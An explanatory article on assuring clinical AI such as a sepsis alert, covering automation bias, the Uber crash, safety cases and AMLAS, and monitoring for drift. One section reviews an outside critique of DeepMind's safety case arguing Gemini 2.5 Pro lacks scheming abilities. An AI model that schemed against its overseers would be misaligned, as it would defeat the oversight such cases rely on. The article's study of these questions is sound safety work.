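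Some uncertain cases need more information before anyone decides. The National Academies give the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, where it may be able to recognise the object. It should also keep well clear if the object might move. Similarly, a middling sepsis score could prompt a lactate test and a second set of measurements an hour later.

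### Why novelty detectors can't be fully validated

A system must recognise unfamiliar cases before it can abstain on them. A novelty detector compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input is too different.

A novelty detector that relies on a neural network's internal representation can miss unusual inputs, because the network learns to represent only the features that help with its training task. For example, a network trained to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs on chest X-rays may discard details of the ribs, which don't help with that task. An X-ray that shows a rare bone tumour can then have almost the same representation as a healthy one, so the detector won't flag it. More varied training data make this less likely, but the National Academies point out that no data set is certain to include every kind of variation that matters.

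The detector is hard to test on unfamiliar diseases because developers who can collect examples of one will usually want to train the model on them, which makes the disease familiar. The test described earlier, on conditions held back from training, covers only the kinds of novelty that somebody thought of. If the detector flags all 300 held-back cases, its miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 1%, by the rule of three, but this is little evidence of how well it would detect a disease that doesn't yet exist.

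A detector that checks whether the system is still inside its operational domain is easier to test, because engineers can list many of the ways the system might leave it. The sepsis alert, for example, would be outside its domain if it were used on a patient under 18, in a maternity ward or with a new type of laboratory analyser. The National Academies suggest collecting examples from all around the edge of the domain and having independent teams choose the test cases. Ordinary software can check a patient's age, but other checks rely on learned components, which also make mistakes. For instance, a car that detects fog with its cameras relies on images that fog makes worse.

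Novelty detectors are worth having because they can catch many unfamiliar cases. But engineers should not assign them a precise failure rate in risk calculations made before release. Engineers should also keep hard limits and backups that work even when the detector flags nothing.

### Staff as a component with a failure rate

The sepsis alert has no effect until a person responds to it. In its fault tree, the hospital assumed that nurses act on 90% of correct alerts. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 80% and correctly flags 400 of 500 patients with sepsis, but an audit finds that staff act in time on only 60% of those alerts. The alert then helps 240 of the 500 patients, or 48%.

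Even that figure overstates the alert's benefit, because staff would have recognised some of the 240 without it. If they recognise 60% of cases unaided, only 96 of these patients benefit from the alert.

The hospital required staff to recognise 88% of sepsis cases in time. With the audited response rate, the earlier formula gives:

1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 79%

A perfect model would raise this only to 84%, so the hospital cannot meet its requirement by buying a better one. It could meet the requirement with the present model if staff acted on about 88% of correct alerts.

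### Automation bias

People can also fail by trusting a system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating on a standard scale of suspicion:

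| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these figures held in practice, radiologists would be weak monitors. If a system made 10 errors in 1,000 cases, inexperienced readers would leave about 8 uncorrected and very experienced readers between 5 and 6. The real numbers may be better, because the experiment had far more wrong suggestions than a working system would and the readers' decisions affected no patients. But rarer errors might make readers less watchful.

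An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is relevant to the sepsis alert because a doctor may likewise assume that a patient without an alert doesn't have sepsis.

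*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans and found that false AI findings swayed inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 7 of 30 readings unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without it.

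People can also judge an image correctly and still follow bad advice about what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to match the AI. A hospital that checks only whether doctors read images correctly would miss these changes.

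Training may help doctors catch a language model's errors, but it does not solve the problem. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the course reduced this effect.

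### The Uber crash

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how a company can come to rely on one person as its last safeguard.

The automated driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It did not identify the collision as imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

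Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in such an emergency because its engineers were worried about false alarms. The system did not warn the operator during that second. It then calculated that it could not avoid the crash within its braking limit, and its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. At 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

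The operator was supposed to intervene. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had also removed other safeguards:

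- Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, its braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed ideal sensors.
- About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.
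- A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. They also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. A more conscientious operator might have prevented this crash but would not have removed the underlying problem.

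Uber's later changes relied more on engineering. It changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's systems could stay on, and let its software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. It also put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### Alert fatigue and the Penda study

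Uber held back braking because false alarms are a problem. In a hospital, frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention even to correct alerts. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with an AI adviser made fewer errors in Penda Health's Nairobi clinics. They also describe how Penda designed the adviser to avoid alert fatigue.

Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version of the tool, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The next version reviews every visit automatically, but the clinician still makes the decision. A green tick means the tool found no problem, a yellow bell marks advice the clinician may open, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to read and acknowledge a serious concern.

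The team needed many attempts to get the timing and thresholds right. They first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. The software now checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on from it. Early versions showed too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history, so the team relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

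The reduction in errors grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the adviser. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before the software pointed them out.

A later trial tested whether patients benefited. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the adviser and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit, though a modest one remains possible. Experts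 rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as better. The trial found no harm from the adviser, but it was too small to detect rare harms.

Clinicians' responses to red alerts may help explain the weak result. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% and partly in 57%, and the experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72%. This is the opposite of automation bias, and a hospital that urged staff to trust the AI more might create that bias instead. It would do better to find out why clinicians rejected good advice. They might have been short of time, or the patient might have been unable to pay for a test.

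### Do people lose the skill to take over?

A fallback to human judgement works only if people can still do the task. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland raised doubts about whether they can. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the study, which compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. None of these colonoscopies used AI assistance. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

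The fall is large enough to matter, but AI may not have caused it. The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed in the proportion of men and women and in how many were sedated. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but they did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

A prospective Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

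| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, their later results were about the same as before. This trial also has weaknesses, since three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all the doctors knew the AI was temporary. The two studies leave the size of any loss of skill uncertain, and neither followed doctors for years of routine use. A cautious hospital could regularly have staff work without the AI and compare their results over time, which would also prepare them for when the AI fails.

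### When human oversight works

People can be effective safeguards under the right conditions:

- **They have time.** Uber's operator would have had at most four seconds. A nurse who receives an early sepsis alert may have an hour.
- **They have separate information.** A nurse who examines the patient may notice something that the model's inputs leave out. A doctor who rereads the same laboratory results is more likely to share the model's blind spots.
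- **Checking is easier than repeating the task.** Sánchez suggests this as one reason why AI has helped radiologists, who can quickly inspect a marked spot, more than doctors working on complex diagnoses. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the doctors still failed to benefit from advice that was better than their own.
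- **They can act.** The person needs the authority to overrule the system, a usable alternative and enough colleagues to cover the other patients.
- **Someone measures their performance.** Airport security staff, for example, see occasional fake weapons on their X-ray screens, which shows managers how many they catch and keeps the staff alert. A hospital could do something similar by adding known errors to simulated cases.

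These conditions are demanding, so engineers disagree about whether human oversight should count as a main safeguard. Supporters argue that people can respond to situations no designer foresaw, and can talk to the patient. Many hospital systems also have no other practical safeguard, because no simple rule can determine whether a summary of a patient's notes leaves out something important. The MASAI trial is also encouraging, since radiologists with AI support found more cancers with a similar rate of false positives.

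Human oversight can be much weaker in practice than it looks on paper. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that people and AI will catch each other's errors. A company can also use a nominal human check to avoid building a hard limit or a backup, and then blame the person doing the check when something goes wrong.

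The critics are right about fast systems that rarely fail, where a person should be at most an additional safeguard. In slower work, human oversight can reasonably be a main safeguard if the hospital uses its measured success rate in risk calculations. For the sepsis alert, that means using the audited 60% until a new audit shows an improvement.

Hospitals can also reverse the roles, as Penda did, by having clinicians make the first decision and software check it. If the software misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without the software, provided clinicians remain as careful as before. The eye-tracking study suggests they may not, so hospitals still have to measure how many errors clinicians catch on their own.

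## Arguing that the system is safe

The hospital now has a hazard log, test results for each patient group and an audit of how staff respond to alerts. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence justifies using the sepsis alert on patients. In many industries, engineers support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses this common definition.

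Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017, which killed 72 people. With safety cases, the regulator sets goals and the company has to show how it meets them. This approach suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, but it depends heavily on the quality of the company's argument.

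### A small safety case for the sepsis alert

A safety case has five main parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, audit or other record that supports a claim. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. The context is where and how the claim applies. An assumption is something the author relies on without proving it in the case.

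Engineers often draw these parts as boxes joined by arrows. In Goal Structuring Notation, claims are called "goals", arguments are called "strategies" and evidence is called a "solution" (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

Suppose the developers have retrained the sepsis alert with more patients from the small group, in which it used to detect only 40% of cases. A separate team has then tested the new version. One branch of the safety case might run like this:

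| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The alert is acceptably safe to use on the hospital's adult general wards |
| Context | The alert prompts nurses to examine patients before any doctor has begun treatment, and staff continue their old checks |
| Argument | The alert is acceptably safe if the hospital has controlled every hazard in its log |
| Claim about one hazard | Staff recognise at least 88% of sepsis cases in time, in every patient group |
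| Argument | Staff will reach 88% if the model's sensitivity is at least 80% |
| Assumptions | Nurses act on 90% of correct alerts, and the model and the staff miss different patients independently |
| Claim about the model | Sensitivity is at least 80% in every group, counting only alerts that come before any order for sepsis tests or treatment |
| Evidence | In the small group, the alert detected 212 of 246 cases, or 86% |

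The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 81% to 90%, so the true value is probably above 80%. If the assumptions hold, staff will recognise about 91% of cases in this group in time.

A critic could accept the test result and still reject the top claim. The hospital's audit found that staff acted in time on only 60% of correct alerts. At that rate, staff would recognise about 81% of cases, short of 88%.

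The other parts can be challenged too. The test patients may have come from hospitals with faster laboratories, which would weaken the evidence. The argument from the hazard log fails if nobody logged an important hazard, such as a laboratory that reports lactate in different units. The context may also change. If nurses stopped their old checks and relied entirely on the alert, they would recognise only about 78% of cases, even if they acted on 90% of correct alerts. Finally, someone chose 88% as acceptable, and patients might reasonably ask why a hospital should accept recognising 12 cases in 100 too late.

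### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Each of its six stages starts from a pattern, which is a reusable outline of an argument with blanks to fill in, and ends with a completed argument. The other inputs and outputs are:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its setting and the learned component | The safety requirements that the component must meet |
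| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements from stage 1 | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they are valid |
| 3. Data management | The model's requirements | Data requirements with a justification; data for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the team produced the data; validation results |
| 4. Model learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The model, internal test results and a log of design decisions |
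| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results and a log of how the team obtained them |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; descriptions of the system and its setting; realistic scenarios | A log of expected errors, and test results for the complete system |

The stage 1 requirements do not mention machine learning. For the sepsis alert, one requirement might be to warn a nurse in time for treatment. In stage 2, the developers turn this into numbers, such as a sensitivity of 80%. They also have to cover robustness, for example by stating how well the model must work when a laboratory result is late.

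In stage 3, the developers specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of its training data, although hospitals would use it for women too. A written requirement for balance would have exposed the imbalance before training.

Unlike the other data, the verification data are meant to expose realistic ways the model can fail, including combinations of difficult conditions that are rare in ordinary records. The people who collect them keep them from the developers, who might otherwise correct the particular failures without fixing the underlying weakness. In stage 6, the developers list the errors they still expect and show that the surrounding system can cope with them. If the results are poor at any stage, the developers may have to return to an earlier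 one.

AMLAS has two important gaps. First, it assumes the system safety requirements are correct, so if the hospital has overlooked a hazard, even a flawless AMLAS argument will omit it. Second, many of the claims in its patterns state that something, such as the data or the development process, is "sufficient", and the developers have to decide what that means. The method was designed mainly for models trained once on labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with these traditional components, not large language models.

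### Guidance and standards in England

A project at the University of York concluded that AMLAS matched practice in healthcare closely enough to need only a supplement. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in 2023, provides one. It recommends that clinicians help describe how patients move through care, write the safety requirements, check the data and test the integrated system. It also recommends that manufacturers set a requirement for drift in stage 2 and show in stage 6 how they meet it.

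The guidance also states that, contrary to a common belief, past records can be biased even when they come from the hospital where the model will run. Equipment, procedures and patients change over the years, and each change can bias the records. It recommends that the manufacturer and the hospital agree on who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it. If a manufacturer says it can do the monitoring alone, the hospital should ask for clear evidence.

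Two English standards call for safety cases for health software, whether or not it uses machine learning. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks and appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a supplier must hand over a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. DCB0160 applies to organisations that use the software, so a hospital must assess the risks of using it on its own wards. For the sepsis alert, these would include nurses dismissing correct alerts.

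NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018. NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but for now health bodies have a legal duty only to "have regard to" them. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers.

NHS England is revising its digital clinical safety standards. According to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Before that, NHS England held 11 focus groups, all of which wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. They also said that the standards leave out AI governance and that the checks on compliance are too weak. A hospital today may therefore receive a safety case that no one outside the manufacturer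 has examined.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis patients in intensive care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the system's developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients, divided into four-hour blocks. For each block, the system assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment. The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm favours choices that earn a high reward, in this case the patient's survival for 90 days.

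Festor and colleagues applied the principles of AMLAS to this system. Experts do not agree on the best doses for sepsis, so the team used clinical opinion and published research to define four choices that would usually be dangerous. They then counted how often clinicians had made each one in past records:

| Patient's condition | Dangerous choice | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 decisions (54%) |
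| High blood pressure | The maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and a large build-up of fluid | The maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The safety requirements were constraints against these choices. The original AI Clinician already made three of them less often than clinicians did, and showed no significant difference on the third in the table. The team then retrained the model, subtracting 30 points from its reward for each dangerous choice, an amount they found by trial and error. Across 984,269 decisions, clinicians made 21,489 dangerous choices, the original model made 20,079, and the retrained model made 18,929, or 12% fewer than the clinicians.

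The improvement is modest because a penalty discourages a choice without forbidding it. A hard limit on vasopressors would be stricter, but it would block some doses that doctors choose deliberately, since a few patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure.

The researchers also estimated the total reward that each set of choices would earn. The retrained model scored 90, the original model 99.5 and the clinicians 0. These estimates come from records in which clinicians, not the model, chose the doses, and they depend on how the researchers defined the reward, so they do not show that more patients would survive.

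The study has other limits. Festor and colleagues did not measure whether the dangerous choices had harmed anyone, and some of the choices may have been sensible, for example in patients who were dying. They chose hazards that the available data could reveal and left out others, such as giving extra fluid to a patient with heart failure. They did not carry out the data management and deployment stages of AMLAS. The results would support a claim that the retrained model makes these four errors less often on past records, but a hospital would need much more evidence before using it.

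In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) worked with a different sepsis model and examined sudden changes in vasopressor dose, a hazard that is not among the four. Such changes can make blood pressure collapse or disturb the heart's rhythm. The researchers' main requirement was that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", and five supporting requirements covered matters such as the model's inputs, its reward and the selection of patients.

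The researchers built the model to satisfy all five supporting requirements, yet it recommended a large sudden change for 35% of the 2,160 test patients, while clinicians had made such a change for only 3%. This step in the argument was weak because the supporting claims could all be true while the main claim was false. After the team modified the model, its rate fell to 8%. Whether that is "close to" 3% is debatable, and a numerical requirement would have settled the question.

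### Whole systems and models that change

AMLAS deals with one learned component. Habli and colleagues, who also work at York, fit it into a larger structure called the BIG Argument, which stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The aim is to weigh safety alongside values such as privacy and fairness, to connect the ethical and technical sides, and to build on established safety practice. The structure has four modules:

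- **Ethics.** The top claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected.
- **System safety.** This module covers the complete system, including staff, monitors and backups, both inside its operational domain and when it leaves it.
- **Purpose-specific model.** This is where AMLAS fits, with its argument about a model trained for one task.
- **General-purpose model.** The evidence here concerns a model that its developers built without a particular use in mind. It comes from tests of the model's abilities, independent audits and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

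The ethics module can change the conclusion. If the sepsis alert reduced late treatment overall but increased it in the small group, as in the earlier example, an argument based only on total harm would succeed, but the fairness claim would probably fail.

The system module depends on knowing how people work in practice. Habli and colleagues describe intensive care units where the written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse gives a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to go ahead and write the prescription afterwards. Software that required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

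For a hospital product that summarises notes, the language model's developer could supply evidence for the last module. The hospital would still need its own argument about what happens when a summary omits an allergy. The structure makes this division of work clear, but parts of it are underdeveloped. Habli and colleagues describe the existing templates for general-purpose models as preliminary, and admit that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into specific requirements.

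An aircraft's safety case can stay largely the same until engineers alter the design, but a language model can change whenever its supplier updates it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, provide templates that link claims to live measurements and to updates. For example, a hospital could claim that fewer than 1 in 100 summaries omit an allergy, and tie that claim to one version of the model and to regular checks of a sample of summaries. After an update, the claim would count as unsupported until the hospital had repeated the checks.

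Another of their patterns is for tasks with no certain right answer, where developers argue that the AI adds no more risk than the existing process. This is often the only practical comparison, but it can set a low standard. If nobody has measured how often doctors' summaries omit allergies, the claim that an AI is no worse than doctors is little evidence that the AI is safe.

### The case against safety cases

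A safety case can be well documented and still be wrong. Because its author sets out to show that the system is safe, they tend to look for support and explain away evidence of flaws. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for this reason. Someone writing the sepsis alert's safety case would naturally cite the successful test on 246 patients, but might never ask for the audit that undermines it.

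The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for decades, and that preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues support safety cases, but they accept that this can happen wherever people produce the document without changing how they think about safety. They also accept that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

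There is also no reliable way to measure how confident to be in a safety argument. Suppose the safety case for the sepsis alert depends on 20 claims, and experts are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But the claims are probably not independent, and each 95% is a guess. Deleting one claim about a hazard would also raise the result to about 38% without making the system safer.

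These criticisms are strong, but most of them also apply to other ways of approving a system. Without a safety case, the hospital's managers would still rely on the assumption that nurses act on 90% of alerts. They would be less likely to see it written down, and so less likely to compare it with the audit.

### Doubts and outside reviewers

One remedy is to include doubts in the case. For each claim, the developers list reasons why it might be false, which engineers call defeaters, and either answer them or mark them as unresolved. For the sepsis alert, one defeater would be "nurses ignore many correct alerts", which would stay unresolved because of the audit. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, the best argument they can make that the system is unsafe.

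It also helps if the reviewers do not work for the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors, with access to unpublished information, for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The proposal aims to stop companies from "grading their own homework". But independence alone is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and the official review criticised that adviser for failing to do its job properly.

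Some AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that this work borrows the term and basic idea from older industries but differs greatly from their practice. In particular, this work rarely gives enough attention to controlling hazards throughout a system's life.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one such case in detail. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Six outside reviewers compared the case with what older safety-critical industries would expect, and found several things missing:

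| What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| A definition of the harm | The case did not define "severe harm". The reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident |
| A description of the system | It was unclear whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards |
| A description of the setting | The case applied to "internal deployment" but did not specify which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. Google has about 185,000 employees |
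| A period of validity | The case did not explain what behaviour would make it invalid, although developers were working to improve some of the abilities it relied on the model lacking |
| Hazard analysis and level of rigour | DeepMind had published no analysis of hazards, and no assessment of how much rigour the possible harm called for |

The reviewers also found a defeater for one of the main premises, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A mistake can be enough if they have access to a system that many others depend on. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

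DeepMind may have done work that would fill some of the gaps but not published it. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the case to decide about deployment or had written it as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing an argument that outsiders could examine.

Two of the reviewers tried to work out formally how strongly the test results supported the claims. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were "not directly useful". Asking what the terms meant and searching for counterexamples were more productive, and neither needs special mathematics.

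The review took about four months of one person's time. A hospital could arrange a much smaller version for the sepsis alert by asking a doctor and an engineer from another hospital to spend a few days arguing that the alert should stay switched off. They would need the hazard log and the audit as well as the finished safety case, because the safety case might leave out unfavourable results.

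## Monitoring and changing a system in use

A safety case for the sepsis alert describes the hospital as it was when engineers tested the alert. Patients, treatments and laboratory equipment change afterwards, and the alert can get worse even if its software stays the same. Engineers use the term "drift" for changes over time in a deployed model's inputs or performance.

Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a practical guide for laboratories, cites a study of 128 combinations of models and data sets from several fields, in which 91% got worse over time. The guide cautions that this figure does not estimate how many medical tools will get worse.

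*Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems after their release. One system's AUROC fell from 0.82 at validation to 0.78 after more than six months in use, and its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.71. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one means the model's high risk estimates are too high and its low ones too low. A second system's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and its slope from 0.99 to 0.69. Both systems still ranked patients nearly as well as before, but their probabilities had become much less accurate, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have underestimated the problem.

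### Four kinds of change

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, distinguishes changes in patients, equipment and clinical practice. The model itself can also change.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Sepsis becomes half as common | A larger share of alerts are false |
| Practice | Doctors start ordering a lactate test for every new patient | A model that treats the order as a warning sign scores everyone too high |
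| Equipment | A new laboratory analyser reads lactate 10% higher | Scores rise although patients are no sicker |
| The model | The vendor installs a new version | Errors may rise, fall or move to different patients |

A change in patients can make the alert less useful without making its sensitivity or specificity any worse. Suppose sepsis cases fall from 500 to 250 a year, while total admissions stay at 10,000:

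| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 500 | 250 |
| Correct alerts (80% of cases) | 400 | 200 |
| False alerts (10% of other patients) | 950 | 975 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 17% |

The model's probabilities are now too high as well. If patients with and without sepsis look the same as before, a score of 30% corresponds to a risk of about 17%. The developers can correct this by subtracting 0.72 from the constant b₀ in the model's formula, without retraining the other weights. This recalibration makes the scores accurate again but doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so the hospital still can't get back to 30% correct alerts without raising the threshold and missing more cases.

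Changes by an outside supplier, such as an unannounced update to a language model, are harder to notice. Lenz points out that American quality rules require new verification after a design change, but a generative device's performance may drift even without a design change. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise notes could run the same 100 old notes through it every week. Because the notes stay the same, differences in the summaries beyond the model's usual variation would suggest a change in the software rather than in the patients.

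### A monitoring loop

Monitoring works as a loop in which the hospital chooses indicators and thresholds, collects outcomes, detects changes, investigates them and acts.

The first step is to choose what to measure. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* suggests error rates, calibration, results for each patient group, missing data, the number of alerts and how often staff override them. The hospital should set thresholds before it sees any results, because people can easily explain away a bad month. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for stopping the system. For example, the hospital might investigate if sensitivity seems to have fallen below 80%, and switch the system off if it falls below 60%.

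Next, reviewers have to find out which patients had sepsis. They should include a random sample of patients without an alert, because a hospital that checks only flagged patients won't find the cases the alert missed.

A monthly count of missed cases goes up and down by chance, so a small but lasting rise is hard to see. The cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM) addresses this by adding up small excesses from month to month:

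S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − k)

- x_t is the measurement in month t, here the number of sepsis cases the alert missed.
- μ₀ is its expected value when all is well. The alert misses 100 cases a year, or 8.3 a month.
- k is an allowance for small variations. Engineers often set it to half the change they want to detect. If sensitivity fell to 70%, misses would rise by about 4 a month, so k is 2.
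- S_t is the running total, which starts at 0 and never goes below it.
- h is the alarm threshold, here 8. The rule raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

| Month | Missed cases (x_t) | x_t − 8.3 − 2 | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | −3.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 13 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 14 | 3.7 | 8.8 (alarm) |

A common alternative is to raise an alarm only when a single month's count is more than three standard deviations above average, which here means more than 16 misses. That rule would not have raised an alarm in any of the six months. Lowering the threshold h would make CUSUM raise an alarm sooner but cause more false alarms.

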